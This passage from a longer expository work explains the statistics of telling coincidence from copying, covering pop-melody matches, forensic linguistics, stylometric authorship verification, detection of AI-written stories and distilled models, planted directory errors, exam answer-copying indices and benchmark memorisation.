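Frieler and Riedemann (2009), in *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, count 13¹⁶, or about 6.7 × 10¹⁷, possible one-bar melodies. They divide the bar into sixteen time slots, each of which can hold any of the octave's twelve notes or none. If songwriters chose among these melodies at random, two songwriters would almost never write the same bar.

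However, nobody would want to sing most of these sequences. Frieler and Riedemann estimate that there are only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ plausible four-bar pop melodies. There are over four million times as many possible single bars, even though a single bar is only a quarter as long. The style of a particular song narrows the choice further.

A new song can also match any older one, so the expected number of matches depends on the number of pairs. Suppose a million songwriters each picked one of the 1.5 × 10¹¹ plausible melodies at random. The chance that a given pair would match would be 1 in 150 billion, but a million songwriters form about 500 billion pairs, so we would expect about three exact matches.

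Songwriters also prefer some melodies to others. If two people choose independently but have the same preferences, the chance that they choose the same melody is

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where each p is the probability of choosing a particular melody. This sum is smallest when all the melodies are equally likely. If 90 percent of choices instead fell on the most appealing 1 percent of melodies, it would be about 81 times as large, and we should expect about 270 exact matches among the million songwriters. Counting the plausible melodies therefore gives only a minimum for the rate of coincidence. The true rate depends on songwriters' habits, which researchers have to observe.

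### Inventing melodies over the same chords

Defendants in copyright suits often claim independent creation, and Frieler and Riedemann tested how likely it is in pop music. They asked 16 people to invent short, catchy melodies over a backing track that used one of the most common chord sequences in pop (C, A minor, F and G in the key of C major). They compared the melodies with each other and with those of five hits that have the same chords and a similar tempo.

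Each set of comparisons contained at least two very similar pairs. Both close matches to hits came from one songwriter, who had put together a phrase almost identical to one in Pink's "Just Like a Pill" and another almost identical to one in Sam Cooke's "Wonderful World". Listeners rated the similarity of one pair at 8.17 out of 10.

The songwriter vaguely knew both hits, so he may have remembered them without realizing it, as the judge thought George Harrison had done with "He's So Fine". This is why Frieler and Riedemann answered their own question only with "definitely maybe". The matches between participants are better evidence of independent creation, because they presumably had not heard each other's melodies. But two participants could still have half-remembered the same song.

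Klaus Frieler later wrote about the experiment again with the music psychologist Daniel Müllensiefen, in a chapter of *Tipping Points* (2020), a German volume edited by Schrör, Fischer and colleagues. They put the number of participants at 30. They also report that when the experiment was repeated at a public science event, a woman with no formal training sang "Wonderful World" almost note for note. The 2009 paper had left open whether the matches were independent, but in the chapter they treat the matches as unconscious borrowing. They suspect that professionals borrow at least as often, because professionals remember more music, although a co-writer may notice in time.

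The experiment made matches more likely than in ordinary songwriting because everyone worked with the same chords, tempo and accompaniment, and a melody has to fit its chords. The researchers had also chosen the five hits because they shared those chords. But there were only five hits to match, while a newly released song could match any of millions. The experiment shows that close matches occur easily under tight constraints, but not how often they occur in pop music in general.

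### Fragments that pop songs share

For the same chapter, Frieler and Müllensiefen analysed 12,000 pop melodies. A computer program cut each melody into overlapping fragments of four to seven notes and counted how many other songs contained each fragment. One fragment in the chorus of "Yellow Submarine", the same note sung four times in a row, occurs in 83 percent of the songs.

When the program recorded only the pitch intervals, a typical melody consisted entirely of five-note fragments that each occurred in at least 100 other songs. Seven-note fragments found in other songs still made up about 90 percent of a melody. This is partly because repeated notes make up about a quarter of an average pop melody. In a collection of 450 Irish, Polish and German folk songs, every four-note pattern of intervals occurred in at least three songs.

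Fragments are much more distinctive when the program also records the rhythm and the position in the bar. The table gives the average share of a pop melody made up of fragments found in at least 2, 10 or 25 songs.

| Fragments with rhythm and position | In at least 2 songs | In at least 10 songs | In at least 25 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four notes | 91% | 71% | 57% |
| Six notes | 40% | 12% | 7% |

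About 85 percent of the seven-note fragments occur in only one song in the collection. A match of seven notes with the same rhythm can therefore be good evidence of copying, while a four-note match is almost worthless. Percent Melodic Identity, the measure researchers have tested against court decisions, leaves out rhythm, which is much of what makes a fragment rare. The 85 percent figure depends on the size of the collection, and a smaller share of fragments would be unique among ten million songs.

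Frieler and Müllensiefen conclude that composing a pop melody is mostly a craft of recombining familiar pieces, and that copyright should protect only longer stretches, such as a whole verse or chorus. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. A melody made of common fragments can still be unusual, just as most long English sentences are new even though they consist almost entirely of common words. How much of a melody the law should protect is a policy question.

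In *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie* (2020), Frieler and Müllensiefen propose measuring how ordinary a disputed melody is by averaging the information content of its fragments. Information content, like the rarity weights Pendzich and Müllensiefen gave to motives, is a logarithm that is higher for rarer fragments. If we take the share of songs containing a fragment as its probability, the repeated note from "Yellow Submarine" has about 0.3 bits, and a fragment found in one song in a hundred has 6.6 bits.

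Musicologists have used large collections of music in court. After a jury found that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" infringed a song by the rapper Flame, fifteen musicologists signed a brief that pointed to many earlier works containing the disputed figure. They had found these works in databases of folk and classical themes. The judge set the verdict aside in 2020 because the melody was not original enough.

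### How quickly wording becomes unique

A writer has thousands of words to choose from at each step, so a string of words should become rare sooner than a string of notes. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard demonstrated this with Google searches in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (2004). He searched for longer and longer parts of a sentence from the case of Robert Brown, who was appealing against his conviction in England.

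| Search, one word longer each time | Google results |
|---|---|
| "I asked" | 2.17 million |
| … her | 284,000 |
| … if | 86,000 |
| … I | 10,400 |
| … could | 7,770 |
| … carry | 7 |
| … her | 4 |
| … bags | 0 |

The counts fall unevenly. Adding "could" removes only about a quarter of the results, because it is an obvious next word, while adding "carry" reduces them more than a thousandfold. How rare a string is therefore depends on how predictable each word is after the ones before it. Length matters mainly because a longer string is more likely to include an unpredictable word.

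The sentence appeared, almost unchanged, in both a statement attributed to Brown and a police record of an interview with him. Brown said that the police had invented the interview record afterwards. Coulthard argued that the same wording was very unlikely to arise twice by chance. To persuade the appeal judges, he planned to use a phrase that the presiding judge, Lord Justice Rose, had spoken in an earlier case, "For reasons we will give later in the day". A Google search found it seven times, always in reports of that remark. Brown's barrister called the demonstration whimsical and left it out, but the court accepted Coulthard's other linguistic evidence and allowed the appeal.

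*On Admissible Linguistic Evidence* (Coulthard, 2013) repeats the searches with an email of disputed authorship from another English trial. "Disgruntled" had 12.8 million results, "disgruntled current former employees" had 55, and adding "or unsuccessful" reduced the count to zero. The example is somewhat unfair because the email had "current/former" in brackets, and few people would otherwise write those two words next to each other. Coulthard was unhappy that his evidence at the trial, which ended with a hung jury, had not covered how common the crucial expressions were.

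In the 2004 article, Coulthard took what he called the "extreme position" that one fairly short string can be conclusive evidence, and he challenged other researchers to measure the error rate, which is how often two people independently write the same string. *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects* (Wright, 2017) tested whether strings of two to six words could match a sample of emails to its author, using 2.5 million words of email from 176 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Four-word strings did best, identifying the author in 70.5 percent of tests, compared with 66.5 percent for six-word strings. Wright's explanation is that longer strings are more distinctive, but writers repeat them less often. Because the result depends on people repeating themselves, it does not provide the error rate Coulthard asked for.

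### Formulas, quotations and technical phrases

A long string can still be common. Coulthard explains his results using the linguist John Sinclair's distinction between two ways of producing a sentence. A speaker can pick one word at a time from many possibilities (the "open choice" principle) or join ready-made phrases (the "idiom" principle). "I don't know what to do" has six words, as many as some of the strings that Google searches did not find, but people probably choose it as a single phrase, so two people who both write it have matched on one choice rather than six.

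Wright describes a study in which another linguist, Samuel Larner, searched 100 personal narratives by twenty people for 13,412 set expressions, such as clichés and proverbs. He found 301 of them, including "in the end" and "at least". Texts by the same person shared more of these expressions than texts by different people, but the expressions could not identify the author of a disputed text.

Quotations are an exception to the rule for another reason. The articles that reported Lord Justice Rose's remark share nine words that hardly anyone else has used in that order, but the reporters could all have taken them from the judge rather than from each other. A rare string can rule out chance without showing which text came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Coulthard makes the same reservation about student essays.

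Technical phrases are rare in general but common among people who do the same work. The disputed email contained the accounting terms "fully expensed" and "recognised some revenue". One possible author was an accountant who used such terms in other emails, and another was a salesman who did not. The terms are good evidence that the accountant wrote the email rather than the salesman, but they would hardly distinguish him from a second accountant. Contracts and software licences are more extreme cases, because their writers deliberately reuse standard wording, sometimes whole paragraphs of it.

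### Measuring chance on comparable works

The chance of a match depends on the length of the shared passage, the rarity of its parts and the constraints that both authors worked under. Google searches reflect the first two but miss most of the third. In Brown's case, both documents described the same event, a man offering to carry a woman's bags. Very few web pages describe such an event, but someone describing it might well write "I asked her if I could carry her bags". The relevant figure is how often separate accounts of that event would contain the sentence, which a search of unrelated pages cannot provide.

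Researchers can measure this more directly by giving people the same task. In an appeal over the "Glasgow Ice Cream Wars", police officers said they had independently remembered identical words spoken by the accused. The psychologist Brian Clifford tested people's memory of a 24-word utterance and found that most could repeat no more than 30 to 40 percent of it exactly. The defence successfully used this result to challenge the officers' claim. Some overlap was likely because the officers were recalling the same utterance, but Clifford's experiment showed that identical versions were unlikely.

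The comparison also has to include possible common sources. In a dispute over "You Raise Me Up", which Josh Groban recorded, the judge excluded the report of the claimant's expert, and the claim then failed. According to Frieler and Müllensiefen's chapter, the judge excluded the report mainly because the expert had not considered what both songs shared with the traditional tune "Londonderry Air", better known as "Danny Boy".

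Alison Johnson's 1997 study of student plagiarism, which Coulthard describes, compared suspicious essays with others from the same batch. Three suspicious essays had 72 different content words in common in their first 500 words. Three essays by students who had not worked together had only 13 in common, most of them central to the topic. All the students were writing on the same topic, so the 13 words give some idea of how much overlap the assignment produces by itself. But one group of three essays is too little to estimate how much this number varies, or how often students working independently would share 30 words, or 72.

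## Identifying authors by writing style

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies on habits that run through everything a person writes, such as how often they use "the" or where they put commas. It can therefore suggest that two texts have the same author even if they share no distinctive phrases. Historians and courts use it to help settle who wrote a disputed text. Detecting copying, however, requires evidence of which earlier text a passage came from, and style is only evidence of who wrote it.

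### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays in favour of the new US Constitution, all under one pen name. Historians later disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of the question in 1964. Hamilton and Madison both wrote formal prose about the same subjects, so the study relied mainly on function words, such as "by", "to" and "upon", which writers need whatever their subject.

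Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per five thousand. In a disputed essay of 2,000 words, we would expect six occurrences at Hamilton's rate and 0.4 at Madison's. Suppose the essay contains none. If occurrences were scattered at random, the probability of this would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent, for Hamilton and e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 67 percent, for Madison. The likelihood ratio is about 270 in Madison's favour.

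Every other word has its own ratio, and under Bayes's rule the ratios multiply if the words are independent evidence. A second word with a ratio of 4 for Madison and a third with a ratio of 2 for Hamilton would bring the total to 270 × 4 ÷ 2 = 540. But a writer who has just used "upon" is more likely to use it again, so Mosteller and Wallace also used a model that allows for such clustering, which makes the ratios less extreme. They concluded that Madison had written all twelve essays.

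*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) reports that function words have since become nearly standard in authorship research. But the Federalist dispute was unusually easy to study because there were only two serious candidates, and both had left plenty of undisputed writing of the same kind.

### Burrows's Delta

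John Burrows proposed a simpler measure in 2002 that works with any number of candidates. The analyst takes the most frequent words in a reference collection and calculates the mean rate μ and standard deviation σ of each. A text's rate f for a word then becomes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the mean:

z = (f − μ) / σ

Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text D and those of a candidate's writing C, over n words:

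Delta = (|z₁(D) − z₁(C)| + … + |zₙ(D) − zₙ(C)|) / n

Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (1.0) | 66 (0.6) | 55 (−0.5) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 26 (−0.8) | 32 (0.4) |
| to | 25 | 4 | 27 (0.5) | 29 (1.0) | 26 (0.25) |

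For candidate A the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so Delta is 1.1 / 3, or 0.37. For candidate B they are 1.5, 1.4 and 0.25, which gives a Delta of 1.05, so A is the closer match. Without the z-scores, "the" would dominate the result because it is so common.

Three words are far too few in practice. Most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words, according to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023). Delta also cannot reject every candidate, because one will always be the closest even if none of them wrote the text.

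### Did one person write both texts?

In many cases there is one suspect and no complete list of alternatives, so the analyst has to decide whether the same person wrote two texts. This task is called authorship verification. The hard part is deciding how similar the texts must be to attribute them to one person, because two strangers' business emails may resemble each other more than one person's emails resemble her diary.

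The impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014, tests whether a disputed text is more similar to a suspect's writing than to texts by other people, the "impostors". As *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a program compares the disputed text with the suspect's writing and the impostors' using a random selection of features, such as common four-character sequences, and repeats this many times with new selections. If the suspect's writing remains the closest match as the features change, the suspect is probably the author. Koppel and Winter made this work on texts as short as 500 words.

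The impostor texts need to be in the same genre as the texts being compared. Nini and colleagues cite a test on chat logs in which accuracy was 92 percent when the impostors were other chat logs, 74 percent with blogs, and 54 percent with business emails or academic articles. The last figure is barely better than chance, presumably because almost any chat log resembles another chat log more than an academic article.

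Nini and colleagues also developed their own method, LambdaG. To reduce the influence of topic, a program first replaces content words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then trains a simple language model on the suspect's sentences and others on sentences by a mixture of reference writers. Each token of the disputed text adds to the score

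λ = Σ log [ P(token | suspect's grammar) / P(token | reference grammar) ]

with the logarithm averaged over the reference models. A positive score favours the suspect.

They tested LambdaG and seven rival methods on twelve collections, each with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. The table shows error rates for four of the collections, calculated from their counts. A false positive is a different-author pair that the method attributed to one person, and a miss is a same-author pair that it attributed to two.

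| Texts | LambdaG, false positives | LambdaG, misses | Impostors, false positives | Impostors, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Amazon reviews | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| Academic papers | 19% | 25% | 14% | 31% |
| News articles | 24% | 35% | 17% | 48% |

A method that works on chat logs may miss nearly half of the same-author pairs among news articles. People have a lot of freedom in how they write chat messages, while editors and house style probably remove much of a journalist's individuality.

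### Likelihood ratios for courts

As in music cases, the court decides whether the suspect wrote the letter, because the answer also depends on other evidence. Forensic scientists therefore increasingly report only a likelihood ratio, which compares the suspect with other possible authors.

Such a ratio is useful only if it is calibrated. If a test contains equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, the pairs given a ratio of 100 should include 100 times as many same-author pairs as different-author pairs. Raw scores are usually badly calibrated. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, report LambdaG scores as high as 3,321 on a scale where 4 means a ratio of 10,000. They suspect that the scores are inflated because the method adds up tokens as if each were independent evidence, even when many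 of them reflect the same habit.

The usual remedy is to rescale the scores using many pairs of similar texts whose authors are known. Such pairs can be hard to find, especially for something like a threatening letter. Barlow and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text, so a score of 60 on a 900-token text becomes 60 / 30 = 2, which corresponds to a ratio of 100. The other multiplies the score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text, which lowers the score most for repetitive texts. The second shortcut did at least as well as the usual rescaling in about 45 percent of tests.

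Researchers judge these systems by the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a cost of 1. A lower cost is better, and a cost above 1 means the ratios do more harm than good. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. For two texts by different authors, reporting a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10 to the sum used to compute the second average, while reporting 1/1,000 adds almost nothing.

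After the usual rescaling, Barlow and colleagues found costs from 0.22 for chat logs to 0.89 for academic papers. The cost depended heavily on text length. It sometimes fell below 0.005 with several thousand tokens of email from each side, but was above 0.9 for all three approaches with only about 100 tokens of a suspect's text messages. The rescaling failed in some of the email tests, giving costs above 1, probably because it was fitted to only 40 pairs.

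Ghatpande and colleagues tested pairs of blog posts by 2,287 Japanese authors, each about 1,000 characters long. Their best combination of methods had a cost of 0.325 and an equal error rate of 9.3 percent, which is the rate of both false positives and misses when the threshold is set to make the two equal. For posts by different authors, the most misleading ratio was about 65 in favour of a single author. For posts by the same author, it was about 250 in favour of different authors. The largest correct ratio was about 10²⁸. A test on a few thousand people cannot show that a ratio of that size is accurate, so a court should not take it literally.

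### What lowers accuracy

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in which research teams test their methods on the same texts. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) reports that the best system in PAN's 2015 English verification task had an AUC of 0.811. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance. By 2021 the best AUC was 0.99, on fan fiction whose authors and fictional worlds were not in the training data.

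According to Wang, that result was less impressive than it looks because same-author pairs in the fan-fiction tasks were also more similar in topic, so a system could do well partly by recognizing the subject. PAN's organizers warned that such scores could make verification seem almost solved. When the 2023 task mixed spoken and written language, one system's AUC was only 0.53. PAN then dropped the task in favour of detecting AI-written text and changes of author within a document.

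The comparisons in this table come from Wang's survey. Each row is from a different experiment, so scores are not comparable across rows. F1 combines false positives and misses into one score, with a maximum of 1.

| Change in the test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of 25 words instead of 900 | F1 nearly 1.00 | F1 0.78 |
| Different-author pairs taken from the same conversation | AUC 0.79 | AUC 0.58 |
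| An unfamiliar genre instead of an unfamiliar topic | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| Authors writing about each other's fictional worlds | 100% correct | 44.6% correct |
| Nine to ten years between the texts instead of one at most | F1 0.90 | F1 0.69 |

The first row comes from a German benchmark published in 2026. Judging one pair of texts, as it does, is easier than picking the right author from a list, as Eder did in a 2015 study also in Wang's survey. This may explain why their results seem to conflict. Eder found that identifying who wrote a novel takes about 5,000 words in English and German, and that more than 60 percent of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Picking from a list also gets harder as the list grows. In another experiment, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with two candidates to 46 percent with 10,000.

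The largest recent benchmark, AuthBench (2026), covers ten languages and 66 genres. Its best verification model had an equal error rate of 7.6 percent. If police used it to compare an anonymous letter with the writing of 100 people, one of whom was the author, it would probably flag seven or eight innocent people. When models searched a large pool for more writing by the same person, the best one had a correct match among its first five results only 26 percent of the time.

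### Same style, different source

If the chatbot in the lighthouse example imitates the author of the 1962 story without using any of that author's sentences, the style may match even though the texts share no passage. The model could have picked up the style from the author's other books or from imitators. If it instead retells the 1962 story scene by scene in its usual prose, the new story derives from the old one, but the style points to the chatbot. The shared seventeen-word sentence is good evidence of a link between the two texts, but it is much too short for a reliable stylometric test.

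People can imitate style deliberately. Barlow and colleagues describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He noticed that she used many semicolons, and he used even more. A method that counts every semicolon as new evidence could give the imitations a higher probability of being Debbie's than the messages she actually wrote.

Language models have had mixed success at imitating the style of particular authors. In one of the 2026 studies that Wang describes, Ishihara had ChatGPT imitate 300 Amazon reviewers. The resulting likelihood ratios were practically worthless as evidence of authorship. Their log-likelihood-ratio cost, which is about 1 when the ratios are uninformative, was between 0.967 and 1.002, compared with 0.677 for human reviews. But in a study of French literature by Icard and colleagues, a classifier that correctly identified 96.6 percent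 of real texts also attributed 66.4 percent of the imitations to the author being imitated. The two results are compatible because, when a classifier must choose from a list of authors, an imitation only has to be closer to its target's writing than to that of the others.

Restyling a text can hide its author. Heavy rewriting by a language model reduced one system's accuracy in identifying blog authors by 66.5 percentage points. The same rewriting made no significant difference for news articles by journalists who each covered a fixed subject, because the subject still identified the writer. Translation changes nearly every word, yet Delta usually identifies the original author rather than the translator. So a derived text sometimes keeps the style of its source even when the two share hardly any wording.

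Even a correct attribution is poor evidence of copying, because an author's separate works tend to share a style. John Fogerty's songs sounded alike because he wrote them, and a novelist's second book will match her first in style without repeating its passages.

Wang, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained a language model to recognize 27 literary authors and found that it relied partly on text it had memorized during its original training. Its accuracy on famous books therefore overstates how well it recognizes style.

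### Breaks in style within a document

Style can help to find copied passages when nobody has the source. In intrinsic plagiarism detection, a program divides a document into short, often overlapping sections, measures the style of each, and flags those that differ from the rest. If a student essay has three pages of plain sentences, the program might flag a later paragraph with long subordinate clauses and unfamiliar punctuation. This method could reveal copying from a book that no search engine has indexed, but it cannot identify the book. It can also wrongly flag quotations, dialogue and a co-author's contributions, and its measurements are unreliable when the sections are short.

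In a closely related task at PAN 2025, systems had to identify which sentences marked a change of author in documents made from Reddit posts. The best system averaged an F1 of 0.870 across three difficulty levels and scored 0.959 on the easiest, where the topics varied. Some of its success therefore probably came from detecting changes of topic, which are not evidence of copying.

These scores do not apply to a chatbot that recites a passage in the middle of its own prose. A sudden change from its usual style to Arthur Conan Doyle's might be obvious, but a user who asks for a Sherlock Holmes story will get imitation Doyle throughout, and a recited paragraph would hardly stand out. The model also chooses each token based on the preceding text, so it may continue in Doyle's style after the recited passage ends. A fair test would need outputs in which researchers had already located the recited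 passages by comparing them with the originals, along with similar outputs that contained none.

### The styles of language models

Language models have recognizable styles of their own. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., April 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories with stories that five models wrote from matching prompts. The human stories came from Books3, a collection of digitized books, and a language model worked out a prompt for each one. Language models then devised 304 questions about storytelling and style, such as how often a story jumps in time, and answered them for every story. *StoryScope* trained a classifier on the answers.

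The table gives macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the possible sources, on stories that were not used for training.

| Information given to the classifier | Human or AI | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling and style | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| Storytelling only | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| 144 ordinary stylometric measurements | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in the six-way test. Ordinary stylometry, which includes rates of function words and punctuation, did best by a wide margin, even though StoryScope's questions cover much more of what readers notice. For example, narrators commented explicitly on the theme 77 percent of the time in AI stories, compared with 52 percent in human stories. GPT-5.4 used gossip as a plot device especially often.

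The case for storytelling features is that they are harder to disguise. When Russell and colleagues had a program rewrite clichés and other typical AI phrasing in 278 stories by Google's Gemini, the storytelling classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent. All these results are for five known models answering the same kind of prompt. A new model, or an old one with different instructions, could be harder to identify.

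Russell and colleagues also checked whether the models had reproduced the human stories behind the prompts. They flagged a pair of stories if the two shared a run of 13 words. They also flagged a pair if shared eight-word runs covered at least 5 percent of the text, at least four of those runs were different, and one continuous match was at least 30 tokens long. To control for stock phrases, they counted only overlap beyond what they found with shuffled human stories. They flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.70 percent. The strongest cases involved classics such as "The Yellow Wallpaper" and "The Legend of Sleepy Hollow".

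Those stories probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so memorization is plausible. But the check measured only overlap in the outputs, not what was in the training data. The overlap could also have come from the prompts. A language model wrote them after reading the human stories, so a distinctive phrase could have passed from story to prompt to output, and shuffled stories would not reveal this. Removing the prompts with flagged stories left the classifier's scores almost unchanged, so it could recognize GPT-5.4's writing without overlapping passages such as those from Washington Irving.

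### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often a larger model. The student can pick up the teacher's writing habits without reproducing any particular output. In this case, a shared style is evidence that the student's writing derives from the teacher's outputs as a whole, rather than from one passage.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates, using tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. Shared strings of words were unreliable evidence. Sequences of parts of speech worked better, because students tended to adopt the grammatical patterns their teachers used often.

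*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes SCOUT, a method that also relies on recurring grammatical patterns. It needs only the models' text. SCOUT builds a profile of each candidate teacher from its responses and compares the student's responses with the profiles, and it can leave the teacher unidentified. In tests on public models that descended from students of DeepSeek-R1 and had received further training from other groups, SCOUT identified the documented teacher every time.

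That is good evidence of power, but every model in that test had a teacher on the list, so the result gives no false-positive rate for models trained without a candidate's outputs. False positives are plausible because two models can acquire the same habits from a common source, such as the same collection of human-written answers. A model may also have absorbed a chatbot's style from web pages that people wrote with its help. In that case the style does derive from the chatbot, but nobody set out to distil it.

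One way to reduce the problem is to compare the student with an earlier model from the same line, as *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) does. The method measures how much more probable a candidate teacher's outputs are for the student than for the earlier model, so habits that the two models share cancel out. It identified the true teacher of several models, including students of DeepSeek-R1, but it requires access to probabilities and a suitable earlier model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) examines the student's parameters instead of its style, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published them.

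The researchers tested the reference-based method on student models that each learned from a single teacher's outputs in the last stage of training. Developers can instead have one model write the training examples and a second model paraphrase them. The researchers do not know whether their method would then identify the first model, the second, a mixture or neither.

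## Shared mistakes and planted text

Style can suggest who wrote a text, and a shared mistake can show which text somebody copied. Two people working separately may both give the right answer because it is right, but they are much less likely to make the same arbitrary mistake.

Suppose two students take an exam with four options per question. Each has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If the first student answers correctly, the second will match her without copying 90 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for copying is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If the first student picks a wrong option, the second will independently pick the same one only one time in thirty, so the ratio can be as high as 30. Two matching errors can multiply the odds of copying by up to 900, while twenty matching correct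 answers multiply them by at most about 8.

### Errors in manuscripts, directories and maps

Editors of ancient texts use the same reasoning to work out how manuscripts are related. They learn little from shared correct readings, because any manuscript could have inherited those from the original. But if two manuscripts are missing the same line, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost copy that already lacked it. Editors discount mistakes that scribes make easily. For example, when two nearby lines end with the same word, a scribe's eye can jump from one to the other, so two scribes may skip the same line independently.

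Courts adopted a similar rule for directories, which resemble each other even when their compilers work separately. *List Pub. Co. v. Keller* (1887) concerned two directories of fashionable society. The court called shared errors "one of the surest tests of copying" and required clear evidence to overcome them. It also allowed a later compiler to check spellings and addresses against the earlier directory, so the compiler could pick up an error without copying the selection of names.

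Shared errors are also evidence that the correct material around them was copied. In *Sub-Contractors Register v. McGovern's C. & B. Manual*, a dispute over a 1946 trade directory, the court treated repeated errors as strong evidence that the compiler had copied other parts of the earlier book too. In *General Drafting Co. v. Andrews* (1930), the Second Circuit compared road maps that did not look alike and used different symbols. But the maps shared many errors and odd spellings, which helped convince the judges that the claimant had made a strong initial case for copying.

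Some publishers plant errors in their works. *As a Matter of Fact* (2021), a law review comment, describes fictitious entries in reference works, some of which serve as "copyright traps" to catch infringers. In *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), a publisher had planted invented people and streets in its directory of Lebanon, Pennsylvania. Ten of the people and four of the streets appeared in a competitor's directory of more than 47,000 entries. The judge still ruled that the publisher had narrowly failed to prove that the competitor copied a substantial part of its book.

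Fourteen invented entries leave little doubt that the competitor copied something, but the share of planted entries that reappeared would better indicate how much. If the publisher planted 15, the competitor probably copied most of the book. If the publisher planted 500, the 14 matches suggest that the competitor copied about 3 percent, unless it checked the entries and removed most of the fakes.

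### Copied exam answers

Examiners cannot usually plant errors in a student's paper, so they have to estimate how many answers two students would share without copying. The Educational Testing Service uses the K-index, which measures unusual agreement between two people's wrong answers. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, raise the problem of a student who copies from someone with no wrong answers, which leaves no errors to match.

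The omega index counts matching correct answers as well. As Sunbul and Yormaz explain, it compares the observed number of matches with the number expected from the suspected copier's ability. Let pᵢ be the probability that a student of that ability would independently choose the same option as the suspected source on question i. Then

expected matches = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

standard deviation = √[p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)]

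ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

If two students give the same answer to 30 of 40 questions, when 18 matches are expected with a standard deviation of 3, omega is (30 − 18) / 3 = 4. On a bell curve, a value this high occurs by chance about once in 32,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence against a student whom an invigilator saw looking at one neighbour's paper. It is weaker evidence if the examiner found the pair by searching the whole hall, because 150 students form 22,350 possible combinations of copier and source, and checking them all would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average. Lewis and Thayer report that the K-index has included a correction based on this kind of calculation since 1996.

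Researchers usually estimate the error rates of these indices by simulation, because in a simulation they know who copied. They choose an acceptable, or "nominal", false-positive rate, often 5 percent. Sotaridona and Meijer, in *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, found that the false-positive rate stayed below the nominal rate for every version of the K-index they tried. Sunbul and Yormaz, in *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices*, simulated 10,000 examinees and tests of 40 and 80 questions. They found the same for omega and for the generalized binomial test (GBT), which calculates the chance of at least the observed number of matches without assuming that the number follows a bell curve. Both indices detected more copying when the test was harder, presumably because independent students then had fewer correct answers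 in common.

But a good average can hide errors for particular groups. *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters* found too many false positives among students of low ability, whom examiners may be especially likely to suspect if they do well. Omega also had less power when strong students copied answers to easy questions from other strong students, because they would probably have given the same answers anyway.

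In *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, Uçar and Doğan (2026) tried to reduce false positives by comparing fewer pairs of students. They simulated groups of 150 students taking a 30-question test, in which weak students copied 10, 40 or 60 percent of a neighbour's answers. One procedure first flagged students whose answers did not fit their apparent ability, for example because they missed easy questions but got hard ones right. It then used the seating plan as evidence of access, comparing those students only with the people in front of them and on either side.

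GBT worked best after one such screen, while omega without a screen had the highest false-positive rate in every condition. But the simulation recorded each answer only as right or wrong, so it left out the most useful evidence of copying, which is whether two students chose the same wrong option.

### Models that reproduce wrong answers

If a language model has memorized a benchmark's answers, it should reproduce the mistakes among them. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all its questions contain errors. In the seven subjects with the most errors, models generally matched the official answer less often on faulty questions than on sound ones. But in professional law and formal logic, they matched it about as often or more often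 on the faulty questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that this "may be evidence of memorisation".

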